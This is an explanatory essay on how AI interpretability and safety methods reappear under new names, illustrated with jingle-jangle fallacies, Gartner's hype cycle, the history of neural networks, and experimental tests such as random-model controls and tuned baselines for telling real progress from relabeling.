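# Recurrence of earlier AI safety and interpretability methods under new names

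## What it means for a method to return under a new name

Researchers have tried many methods for making artificial intelligence systems safe or understandable, lost confidence in them, and taken them up again some years later under another name. Newcomers then think the methods are new, though older colleagues recognise them. The sparse autoencoder, for instance, became popular around 2023 as a tool for sorting the internal numbers of a language model into pieces that a person can read. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, regarded it as a kind of probe, a small classifier that reads some property, such as the grammatical role of a word, from those same numbers. Computational linguists had been using probes on neural networks since about 2016, and soon began to argue about what a successful probe proves. Saphra and Wiegreffe concluded that many of the old objections also apply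 to the newer tool, including that finding information inside a network does not show that the network uses it.

A method that returns under a new name may be technical progress or an old idea relabeled, and how much of the old evidence still counts depends on which it is. If the method is the same, its known failures still apply and researchers don't need to rediscover them. But critics who dismiss a changed method as old may be rejecting a real advance.

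### The technical terms

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. In symbols, a layer computes *h = f(Wx + b)*, where *x* is the layer's input, *W* the weights, *b* the constants and *f* the simple function. The results, *h*, are the layer's activations, which become the input of the next layer. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with the network's input.

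Training sets a network's weights by repeatedly measuring the error in its output on some examples and adjusting every weight slightly to lower that error. The direction of each adjustment comes from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error would change if that weight increased slightly. Researchers can also take the gradient of the output with respect to an input or an activation, which shows how sensitive the output is to small changes in that number. Several methods for explaining networks use these gradients.

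Many probes are linear classifiers that take a network's activations as input. A linear classifier, one of the simplest models to train, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. For example, with activations of 2, 0.5 and 1, weights of 1, −2 and 3, and a threshold of zero, the total is 2 − 1 + 3 = 4, so the output is yes.

A language model is a network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Chat systems write their answers by repeatedly picking from those probabilities. Interpretability research tries to explain what a network computes and why it produces its outputs. An AI safety technique is any method meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, whether by changing the system or by having people and other programs check it. The two overlap because one reason to read a network's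 activations is to detect behavior its makers did not want.

### Four things a revival can be

A revival is renewed work on a method that its own field had largely abandoned or lost confidence in. A method that researchers have used and improved continuously has not been revived, even if it has a new name.

In a *maturation*, the method itself can now do something it could not do before, and someone has shown this by comparing it with the old version under the same conditions. A *substrate gain* is an improvement from better models, more data or cheaper computing that the old method would also have shown. Suppose a method scored 60 out of 100 ten years ago and its renamed successor scores 80 on a modern network. If the old version scores 78 on the same network, nearly all of the gain is substrate gain. If it scores only 61, the method has matured.

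*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a series of papers that credited their improvements to elaborate new network designs. When Melis and colleagues compared the designs on equal terms, the best performer was the plain LSTM, a design for processing sequences that had hardly changed since 1997. The published improvements had come from more careful tuning of the settings that control training. Tuning is neither data nor computing power, but the mistake is of the same kind, because researchers credited the new designs with gains from something the old design could use just as well.

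*Repackaging* is a revival in which the method is essentially the old one and the new name comes with a claim of novelty that the evidence does not support. Someone who reuses an old method under a handier name and cites its inventors is not repackaging it. The term does not imply bad faith, because people can claim novelty sincerely and be wrong.

They are especially likely to be wrong in a case of *independent rediscovery*, where people find a method again without knowing the earlier work. One possible cause, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, is that popular tutorials in their field often begin the literature on language models in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer can finish the whole reading list without seeing any research from the five years before. The rediscovered version may or may not be better than the original.

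These labels describe different aspects of a revival, so several can apply to the same one. For example, a team might reinvent a 1990s method it has never heard of, add a step to handle noisy data, and run it on a network a thousand times larger than any the original inventors had. The reinvention is a rediscovery, the added step is maturation, and the larger network brings a substrate gain. If the team then credits the entire improvement to the newly named method, it has also repackaged the part that didn't change.

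### How names mislead

Psychologists had this problem early because they study qualities that nobody can see, and a test's name is often the main clue to what it measures. Writing about school testing in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, Truman Kelley (1927) described two errors. One is the "jingle" fallacy, which is treating different things as the same because they share a name. Kelley took the term from Edward Thorndike's 1904 textbook, which credited it to a Professor Aikins. Thorndike's example was "college student", a phrase that covers part-time and full-time students, those in residence and those on extension courses, freshmen and graduates. Because the phrase is the same for all of them, people come to reason about it as a single concept.

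Kelley coined "jangle" for the reverse error, which is to take one thing for two because it has two names. He applied the term to "intelligence" and "achievement". He estimated that at least 90 per cent of what general achievement tests measured in schoolchildren was the same as what intelligence tests measured. Any judgement that a child's achievement differed from the child's intelligence therefore had to rest on the remaining 10 per cent of each. The two names had nonetheless led educators to calculate a difference that their tests could barely detect, using an "accomplishment quotient" that divided a pupil's achievement age by the pupil's mental age. Kelley declined to recommend the quotient, and advised that even a quotient of 140 should be read as a true value of probably 110 to 120.

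Both errors are still common in psychology. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, a study that uses language models to sort out such overlaps, gives *grit* and *conscientiousness* as its example of a jangle. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* gives an example of a jingle. It compared average to very skilled readers' scores on two standard tests of "reading comprehension" and found correlations of only 0.21 in one study and 0.15 in another, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relation and 0 would mean none. The two tests can hardly be measuring the same skill.

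The jangle error makes an old AI method look untested because its name is new, while the record of its earlier failures remains under the old name. In the jingle error, a critic hears a familiar name, or supplies one, and applies the old verdict to a method that has changed. According to *Beyond redundancy*, psychologists have guarded more against jangle than against jingle, partly because standard statistical tools find redundant measures fairly easily. As a result, researchers can dismiss real differences as needless new names. Anyone looking for repackaged AI methods runs the same risk, because readers can see similarities between two methods in the papers, but finding differences in performance takes experiments.

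Researchers can make either error without being dishonest. The psychologist Jack Block quoted a 1987 judgement that researchers who lack historical knowledge sometimes reinvent old concepts under new labels, creating useless redundancies (Improbable Research, *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle*, 2020). *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) adds that the growth of research since the Second World War has made parallel fields more likely to work without reference to one another. It suggests suspecting a jangle wherever studies with different theories and designs keep producing results more alike than chance would explain, but says that nobody has yet built a detector that considers theory, method and results together. AI researchers can check more directly by running the old and new methods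 on the same network.

A name can also mislead by suggesting an ability that the method hasn't been shown to have. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized his own field for this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Programmers of the time gave pieces of code names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which described what they hoped the code would do but had no effect on how it ran. McDermott called these names wishful mnemonics. He argued that a researcher who names the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND assumes what he needs to show, and misleads himself most of all. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone would still believe that it does some part of understanding. According to a summary in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, he spent three pages criticizing even the modest label "is a", which programmers put on the links between concepts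 in a knowledge base. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later used McDermott's phrase for one of the fallacies she finds in thinking about AI; *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the passage she quotes.

The G0034 exercise, which describes a method by its operations and leaves out its name, also works on revived methods. A description might say that the method records the activations of the twelfth layer, fits a linear classifier, and reads off the answer. If the old method has the same description, anyone who claims the two differ needs to explain how. The exercise can miss important differences, because a change that takes up half a line in the description can have a large effect on the results.

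In 2018 Lipton and Steinhardt found much the same habits in machine learning, and repeated McDermott's warning that "if we can't criticize ourselves, someone else will save us the trouble". They objected to suggestive definitions, in which authors give a technical term an everyday meaning and so bring in connotations without arguing for them. Their examples include "curiosity" for a training technique, "thought vectors" for a component of a model and, again, "reading comprehension", this time for a task set for machines. One group examined such a task, built from news articles, and found that 73 per cent of the questions could be answered from a single sentence and only 2 per cent required several. The rest were ambiguous or contained errors. Reading comprehension had once been a grand challenge of AI. By 2018, Lipton and Steinhardt complained, it meant accurate predictions on particular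 datasets, and redefining unsolved problems in this way can hide a lack of progress from the field.

They also objected to overloading, where authors use a term with an exact meaning for something else. In mathematics, deconvolution undoes a convolution, a filtering operation such as a blur. Deep-learning researchers took the word from a paper that did concern deconvolution and applied it to networks that use a different operation, the transpose convolution. The overloading of "covariate shift" did more to obscure older work. In statistics, the term means that the inputs to a model change while the rule connecting inputs to labels stays the same. An influential paper on batch normalization, a technique for speeding up training, used it more loosely, and Google Scholar came to list that paper first in searches for the term, ahead of work on the older idea.

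"Interpretability" has a fault of its own. Lipton and Steinhardt class it among what Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which pack several meanings together, so that two papers can seem to be in conversation while their authors have different things in mind. (The word "mechanistic", which many researchers now put in front of it, has since caused a dispute of its own.)

Lipton and Steinhardt could not say how common these bad habits are. They wrote a short paper to provoke discussion at a workshop, chose examples from their own work and from researchers they admired, and only speculated that the habits were spreading. Their examples do show that the habits exist in good research. They also note that peer review in machine learning rewards technical novelty, and they suspect that authors respond with complicated models and decorative mathematics. Giving an existing method a new name takes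 less work than either.

### Good reasons for a new name

Sometimes the method has changed, and the old name would hide the change. Chris Olah, who first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" in public in 2020, has said that he coined it to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods. Circuits are groups of connected units that carry out a task together. Saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier, were facing growing doubts at the time. Saphra and Wiegreffe grant that the approach was new within computer vision, but they criticize what happened after the term moved into the study of language, where researchers were already pursuing similar goals.

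A method that merges two lines of work can also call for a new name, since either old name alone would leave out one of its sources, but it can keep both names instead. Statisticians in psychology had two closely related procedures, specification-curve analysis and multiverse analysis, for laying out the results of many defensible ways to analyse the same data. When Voracek and colleagues combined them in 2019 for use on whole collections of studies, as Hanfstingl and colleagues describe, they put both names in their paper's title, so readers could trace the method back to either procedure.

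Some old names were wrong from the start or became wrong later. An author who writes "transpose convolution" where colleagues write "deconvolution" is correcting a mistake. But Lipton and Steinhardt observe that later authors cause confusion whether they adopt a suggestive term or replace it. They cite a paper that used "upconvolution (deconvolution)" to reach both sets of readers.

Kelley was impatient with the terms "achievement" and "intelligence", but he accepted two words for nearly the same thing when the speaker meant only the small difference between them. For example, one may call a man "upright but not honorable" to draw a fine distinction. By the same rule, researchers may give a new name to a method that is mostly old, as long as their claims for it concern the new part.

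## What the record of technology cycles shows, with neural networks as the example

Researchers and journalists who checked the research firm Gartner's own records found that few technologies follow its hype cycle, a curve for new technologies that Gartner first published in 1995 and has updated every year since. The curve is the best-known version of a common expectation that technologies recover after disappointing their backers. By one estimate, more than half of those that slump never recover, so a comeback may need a special explanation.

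### Gartner's curve

Gartner divides the life of a technology into five stages. It starts with an "innovation trigger", a possible breakthrough that attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product. At the "peak of inflated expectations", some success stories circulate, but there are also many failures. In the "trough of disillusionment", trials fail to deliver, interest wanes and some suppliers go out of business. Investors stay only if the surviving suppliers improve their products enough to satisfy the first customers. Second- and third-generation products appear on the "slope of enlightenment", and mainstream adoption takes off on the "plateau of productivity". Mark Raskino of Gartner told The Irish Times that the full cycle can take 10 to 30 years (*Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*). Gartner judges which stage a technology has reached from stock market activity,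 media mentions and clients' questions.

David Gerard, a system administrator who writes about failed technology promotions, traces the idea to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick drew a graph in which publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's computing department. He wanted to help readers tell which technologies would fail, and he did not assume that a technology would recover after its publicity peaked. Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, adapted his graph in 1995 into a curve on which every technology recovers.

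Fosdick's graph also had a separate line for usefulness, which Gartner's lacks. Gerard agrees with a reader who noticed that Gartner's single line seems to follow publicity down to the trough and usefulness after that. A line drawn this way will dip and recover for any technology that gets publicity early and proves useful late, even if nobody ever lost confidence in it.

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, also found two theories inside the hype cycle model, one about inflated expectations and the other the S-curve, on which a technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. They followed the 46 technologies on Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, photovoltaic generation and power plants that turn coal into gas before burning it), they compared Gartner's results with counts of news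 articles and online searches. They strongly criticized Gartner's method and advised the firm to base it on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases, and their results did not fit the firm's reports. They still thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, though not necessarily with Gartner's model.

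The venture capitalist Michael Mullany traced what became of the technologies on the first chart, from 1995, in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). Their outcomes varied widely. Object-oriented programming had become so common that nobody remarked on it any more. Emergent computing had disappeared from public view, and speech recognition, which had looked nearly finished, took decades longer to mature. Mullany also analyzed all seventeen charts from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the median technology does not follow the cycle. He thinks people believe in the cycle because they remember past predictions as more accurate than they were, and remember the successes around them better than the failures.

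*Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, a blog post that quotes Mullany's conclusion, finds the same plot in academic theories of innovation. In these theories, a young technology struggles against the established order until it wins the market it was destined to win.

In August 2024 The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide use, as railways and the internet did. Cloud computing, solar power and social media grew without a bust. Home 3D printers and carbon nanotubes had their boom and have not returned in any meaningful way. The article also estimated that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough do not rise again.

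Together the two estimates imply that about half of all technologies slump. If 20 in every 100 complete the cycle, and these are the four in ten that recover from the trough, then 50 entered it and 30 stayed there. These numbers are rough, and Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that "vibe-based data" can settle little. Also, if a cycle can take 30 years, a technology that slumped in 2015 and now counts as a failure may still recover.

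Another problem is that anyone who counts by name will record a technology that returns under a new name as one failure and one unrelated success, so the true rate of recovery may be higher than four in ten. Gerard points out that technologies vanish from Gartner's charts and others take their place. The smartphone, for example, first appeared in 2006 on the slope of enlightenment, without having been at the peak.

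### Two booms in the patent record

Patent applications are a firmer measure than expectations because companies pay to file them and each has a recorded date. Ulrich Schmoch, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, tracked patents, scientific publications and market figures such as turnover over long periods. His paper *Double-boom cycles and the comeback of science-push and market-pull* (2007) describes a pattern in which patenting in a field grows to a peak, declines, and then grows again. Schmoch and Thielmann (2012), in *Cyclical long-term Development of Complex Technologies*, report that 22 of the 44 complex technologies Schmoch had examined showed a distinct double boom.

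Scientific publications also grew in two periods separated by stagnation, and their turning points came before those of patents. For instance, publications stopped increasing before patents reached their first peak. Schmoch took this order as a sign that science has a real influence on technology. He found no matching cycle in the markets.

In his explanation, scientific exploration drives the first boom. Companies then cut back because sales do not justify their research spending. Demand for particular applications drives the second boom, which follows a decisive breakthrough. For industrial robots, that breakthrough was complex computer control. Such a breakthrough is an *enabling change*, a specific thing that is now available and whose absence made the method fail the first time.

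These cycles are long. For industrial robots, and for reusable enzymes fixed to a solid support, the first boom peaked about 15 years after the first visible activity, and the second began about 10 years after that. AI research can move much faster. Mechanistic interpretability rose and slumped within about five years of getting its name.

Economic conditions can also hold a technology back. Schmoch and Thielmann cite a study of fuel cells for cars, where patents also rose and fell in cycles. Hydrogen storage was difficult, but the main obstacle was that oil was still too cheap for fuel cells to be profitable. A method can therefore return because circumstances have changed, even if nobody has improved it.

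Schmoch counted two booms in 22 of 44 technologies. The other 22 include any that never slumped as well as any that slumped and never recovered, so the count does not show how often technologies recover from a slump. A field also needs decades to have two booms, so young fields cannot be among the 22.

Kreuchauff (2016), in *Fraktale Doppel-Boom-Zyklen und Querschnittstechnologien*, accepts that the double boom is common but argues that the lull between booms comes when one general purpose technology, meaning one with uses across the whole economy, replaces its predecessor. Earlier writers assumed that the lull came from temporary disillusionment among companies and investors. In Kreuchauff's growth models, two general purpose technologies in succession are enough to produce the two booms, so he concludes that the pattern does not necessarily imply a stage of disillusionment.

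If he is right, some double booms are not revivals, because nobody lost confidence in the field during the lull. Patent counts would follow the same curve under either explanation, so telling the two apart also requires evidence of what people thought at the time.

Schmoch and Thielmann used the double boom to forecast the course of nanotechnology. In their broadest search, patent applications grew strongly until 2007, then more slowly, and fell slightly in 2009. In a narrower search, based on a European Patent Office code for uses of nanotechnology, the decline began in 2005. The number of scientific papers was still growing by 9 percent a year, which did not fit the usual pattern. Schmoch and Thielmann attributed this to generous public funding. They predicted a short, shallow lull followed by a second steep rise, because they expected public money and strong demand to help researchers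 overcome the remaining obstacles sooner than in other fields.

That forecast is hard to judge because it gave neither the length of the lull nor the steepness of the rise. Twelve years later, The Economist still listed carbon nanotubes, one of the field's most famous products, among technologies that had not come back, but one material is weak evidence about a forecast that covered chemistry, optics, electronics and medicine. A fair check would repeat the original patent search with the same terms, since the two searches already differed by several years on when the first boom ended.

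### Neural networks before 2006

Neural networks have lost popularity twice and regained it each time under a new name. In this case, there is good evidence of what people thought.

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, which in its simplest form is a linear classifier. When it wrongly outputs no, its learning rule raises the weights of the active inputs, and when it wrongly outputs yes, the rule lowers them. That July the New York Times reported that the Navy, which was paying for the work, expected the machine to eventually walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

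Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that perceptrons cannot learn some simple functions. The smallest example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct answer is yes only when exactly one of them is 1. A perceptron with these inputs answers yes when *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂* is greater than a threshold *t*. It must answer no when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be negative. It must answer yes when either input alone is 1, so *w₁* and *w₂* must each be greater than *t*. But then their sum is also greater than *t*, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are 1. No choice of weights and threshold avoids this, so neither more training nor a faster computer would help.

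A second layer of units removes the obstacle, but researchers lacked a good general way to train one. Minsky and Papert judged intuitively that extending the approach to more layers would be sterile. The usual story is that their book ended the first wave of neural network research. In a 1996 study of the controversy, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that the proofs alone did not settle the question and that later accounts made them look more decisive than they had been.

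Part of the difficulty was that a perceptron's output jumps from no to yes at a threshold, so a slight change in a weight usually has no effect, and the gradient doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used units whose output changes smoothly. Their procedure, backpropagation, works backward through the layers from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Seppo Linnainmaa had already published the general calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos had described its use for neural networks by 1982.

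Neural networks had clearly matured by their first return. A small network with a middle layer can learn the two-input problem, which a single-layer perceptron cannot learn on any computer, so better hardware cannot explain the difference. Followers of the revival also gave the approach new names, connectionism and parallel distributed processing.

By the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had moved on from neural networks again. Networks with many layers were hard to train because the gradient tended to shrink as it passed back through them. Support vector machines, a rival kind of classifier, had cleaner mathematics and did as well or better on many of the small datasets of the time. In 2000, the organizers of Neural Information Processing Systems, the field's main conference, pointed out that having "neural networks" in a paper's title was negatively correlated with acceptance,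 according to a 2003 paper on handwriting recognition by Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt.

The term "artificial intelligence" had also become a liability. Commentators usually count two "AI winters", periods when funding and enthusiasm collapsed. The first followed the mathematician James Lighthill's harsh report to the British government in 1973. The second followed the failure, in the late 1980s, of the market for expert systems, which were programs built from hand-written rules. John Markoff wrote in the New York Times in 2005 that at the low point some computer scientists had avoided the term for fear of looking like wild-eyed dreamers. Many called their work machine learning, informatics or knowledge-based systems instead.

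Not all historians accept this account of the winters. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), Thomas Haigh argued that the AI research community kept growing through the 1970s, even though some large funders withdrew. If so, a field can gain researchers even as it loses its reputation and its biggest grants.

### What deep learning added

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published *A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets*. They trained a network one layer at a time on unlabeled data before adjusting the whole network, and this got around some of the trouble with many layers. Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and their colleagues soon made "deep learning" the usual name for such work. (Rina Dechter had used the phrase in 1986, for a different technique.)

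In a Facebook post in January 2018, LeCun called deep learning a rebranding of modern neural networks with more than two layers. He proposed renaming the field again, as "differentiable programming", and admitted that this too was little more than a rebranding. The conference organizers' remark about titles helps explain the earlier change of name, which gave the work a chance with reviewers who had stopped taking "neural networks" seriously.

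Most doubters of neural networks changed their minds in 2012, after AlexNet, a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won a yearly contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry.

AlexNet relied largely on older methods. It was trained by backpropagation, and five of its eight layers were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so the network could recognize a pattern in one corner that it had learned in another. Kunihiko Fukushima had published a network with this structure in 1980, and in 1989 LeCun and colleagues had used backpropagation to train one to read handwritten digits.

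The data and the hardware were new. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs, whereas LeCun's 1989 network had learned from about 7,300 digits. AlexNet's training took five to six days on two graphics processors, chips designed for video games that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Railway and internet investors had paid during the boom for the track and cable that made the recovery possible, whereas neural networks benefited from hardware that another industry had developed.

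Some of the training techniques were also new. One was dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each step so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. The network also used units that replace negative values with zero, which made training several times faster than with the usual smooth units. Fukushima had used a similar function decades before, but few people had recognized its value for training deep networks.

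AlexNet did not use the layer-by-layer training that had brought the name "deep learning" into use in 2006. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton acknowledged in a 2015 review in *Nature* that this step turned out to be needed only for small datasets. Deep learning's success therefore did not come from the idea that first made it look new.

A 2010 experiment by Dan Cireşan and colleagues helps to show how much of a gain comes from the method and how much from scale and hardware. They used ordinary backpropagation on a graphics processor to train plain networks, without convolution, on large numbers of slightly deformed copies of the training images. The networks reached an error of 0.35 percent on a standard test of handwritten digits, the best result published at that time. The approach dated from the 1980s, so the gain came largely from more layers, more examples and faster chips.

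The other experiment kept the data fixed. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader for *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022). His reproduction of the original made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test digits. Adding later training techniques, including dropout, reduced that to 32 with the same digits and a network of about the same size, an improvement that counts as maturation.

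Deep learning was thus both a maturation and a substrate gain, and it is hard to say exactly how much each contributed to the 2012 result. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the AlexNet paper, expected further gains from the substrate, saying that its results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". Whether deep learning was also repackaging depends on who was describing it. LeCun did not present the networks as new, but Jürgen Schmidhuber complained that the 2015 review left out earlier inventors, among them Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, who had trained networks with several layers in 1965. A newcomer who knew the field only as "deep learning" could easily have dated its start forty years too late.

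### How often to expect a comeback

The share of similar methods that have returned is a useful base rate for predicting whether an abandoned method will return. The Economist's estimate is about four in ten, but it covers technologies tracked by Gartner and is a weak guide to research methods. Companies hope to sell the technologies Gartner tracks, so these cannot recover without customers. A research method is easier to revive because it needs only a few people with time and a computer. On the other hand, Gartner picks technologies that have already attracted a lot of attention, and most research methods never do.

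A technology can also revive without reaching mainstream use, which is where the recovery on Gartner's curve ends. Neural networks had their first revival in the 1980s and lost favor again within about ten years. Someone judging that revival would have recorded a success in 1990 but a failure in 2000.

Histories of comebacks make abandoned methods seem more likely to return than they are, because they leave out the methods that never did. People still tell the story of the perceptron because neural networks eventually succeeded, but few tell the story of Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used in the early 1980s. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987 and never recovered. A collection of successful returns can show what changed between the first attempt and the second, but not how often abandoned methods return. To estimate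 that, researchers have to start from a list made before anyone knew the outcome, as Mullany did with Gartner's charts.

Hindsight also affects the search for the change that made an old method work. Something always changes in twenty years, so after a success it is easy to pick one change and credit it. The explanation is more convincing if someone identified what the method lacked beforehand, or if an experiment shows that the old method works once that is supplied, as Cireşan's did.

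Gerard observes that people like to invoke the hype cycle when their technology is in the trough, which is when they have the least evidence that it will recover. Fosdick's 1992 article suggests a better test, which is whether anyone is using the technology successfully for real work. Neural networks would have passed that test even in the years when their name hurt a paper's chances of acceptance. By the end of the 1990s, according to the 2015 review, a system built on LeCun's convolutional networks was reading more than 10 percent of all checks in the United States.

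## Tests that separate a better method from a new name

The digit experiments of Cireşan and Karpathy are useful because each changed some things about a neural network and kept the rest fixed. The same approach works for any method that returns under a new name. The six tests below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. Each can mislead, so it is safer to claim that a method has matured when several tests support the claim.

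### Write both methods as procedures

The G0034 exercise is more exact if each description is a formula, or numbered steps where no formula exists. The reader can then mark every term or step that differs between the old method and the new one. If nothing differs, the method has not matured.

Metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together and dissimilar ones far apart, shows how this works. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, set out the formulas that researchers in the field have used as their loss, the error that training tries to lower. The classic one, from 2006, is the contrastive loss:

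*L = [d₁ − m₁]₊ + [m₂ − d₂]₊*

Here *d₁* is the distance between two images of the same kind, *d₂* is the distance between two images of different kinds, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. Training pulls matching images together until they are closer than *m₁* and pushes the others apart until they are farther than *m₂*. The "margin loss" of 2017 has the same formula with *m₁ = β − α* and *m₂ = β + α*. The only new part is that the network learns *β* during training, so a person no longer fixes the thresholds. N-Pairs, InfoNCE and NT-Xent are three names for another loss, and the comparison finds no difference between them.

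Adding a new term to a formula may not improve results. Musgrave and colleagues tested the margin loss and the contrastive loss on three image datasets, and the margin loss did slightly worse on all three. People can also run methods with the same formula differently. A 2016 implementation of the contrastive loss used only half as many pairs as there were images in each batch, so a batch of 32 images used 16 of the 496 possible pairs.

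Writing out the steps can also reveal independent rediscovery. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed methods for shrinking a network by removing some of its weights. It found that a 2015 paper had reintroduced a 1989 rule of removing the weights closest to zero, and that a 2018 paper had reintroduced the 1997 practice of restoring some weights after removing them. Researchers had almost completely ignored the work of the early 1990s, apart from two well-known papers.

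### Rerun the test that exposed the old method

If a method lost favor for a technical reason, someone usually published an experiment that showed the fault. A researcher can repeat that experiment with the old and new versions on the same model. If the new version passes and the old one still fails, the method has improved. For example, a network with a hidden layer can compute XOR, which a single-layer perceptron cannot.

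Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, collected experiments that test saliency methods. They argued that interpretability researchers had relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and had too rarely stated hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Critics of saliency had already proposed several testable requirements. If two images differ in one feature and the network responds differently to them, the method should highlight that feature. If two networks always give the same outputs, the method should explain them in the same way. Many saliency methods failed both tests. In a 2017 experiment, people who saw saliency maps were no better at predicting a network's answers than people who did not. Researchers can apply the same tests to a saliency method revived under another name.

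A new method may pass an old test only because its developers knew about the test. Leavitt and Morcos note that some critics of saliency designed more robust methods, and that later researchers found serious limitations in those too. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) describe a similar pattern across the field in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, where researchers assumed that explanations were faithful to the model until someone checked. They warn that newer approaches could repeat the mistake.

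One example is attention, which computes a weighted sum of a network's internal representations. Researchers took the weights to show how important each word was. But in the older networks where this began, earlier layers had already mixed information between words, so a large weight at the third position might have little to do with the third word. A revived method that passed the old experiments but left the mixing in place would still have this fault, so it helps to design a new experiment that tests for the mixing.

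Some methods lost favor without ever failing a technical test, because they cost too much or because reviewers were tired of them. Fuel cells lost favor in the same way when cheap oil made them unprofitable. This test can't be applied to such methods because there is no failed experiment to rerun.

### Run the method on a random network

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Some results came out positive by chance because the researchers had run many statistical comparisons without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders have all produced plausible findings on networks with random weights. Running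 a method on such a network is called the *random-model control*.

The paper turns this control into a statistical test. Researchers score the method on the trained network, then on *B* copies with fresh random weights, and count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network. If that count is *k*, the p-value is

*p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)*

If none of 20 copies reaches the trained network's score, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the control doesn't need many copies.

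*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment in which linear probes sorted film reviews into positive and negative, using activations from the language model BERT. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomly reset copies of BERT at any layer. For identifying parts of speech, the probes beat those on the random copies only at the middle layers. A revived method improves on the old version in this respect if it finds clearly more in the trained network than in the random ones and the old version does not.

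Much of the information a probe needs to identify a word's part of speech is in the word itself, and it survives random layers. If a probe does about as well on a random network as on the trained one, its success is therefore no evidence that training put the information there, though the trained network may still contain it.

The result also depends on which weights the researchers randomize. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations. As a control, the researchers kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each piece of text before the first layer, and randomized the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. This control measured what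 training the later layers adds to the trained embeddings, whereas randomizing all the weights would have measured what training the whole model adds.

The untrained-network control can expose a flawed measure as well as a flawed method. Musgrave and colleagues found that untrained networks scored as high as 81 out of 100 on a common measure of how well a network groups images, when the dataset had about 20,000 categories. Passing the control doesn't show that a method is new, because the old method may pass it too.

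### Tune the old method and run it on the same model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old method scored 0.70 on the models of its day and its renamed successor scores 0.86 on a current model. The apparent gain is 0.16. Someone then runs the old method on the current model and gets 0.84. The gain divides into two parts:

*0.86 − 0.70 = (0.84 − 0.70) + (0.86 − 0.84) = 0.14 + 0.02*

The substrate gain is 0.14. Only 0.02 comes from the method, and that may be noise if scores vary by as much between runs.

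The comparison also needs a fourth number, the new method's score on the old model, because the first three can't show whether the new method depends on the better model. If the score is 0.71, the new method adds little on either model. If it is 0.55, the new method is worse than the old one on the old model and slightly better on the new one, so it needs the better model to work at all.

A comparison between a new method and an older one is fair only if the older one gets the same data, a similar amount of compute and as much care in choosing its settings. When auditors have compared methods this way, much of the reported progress has often disappeared.

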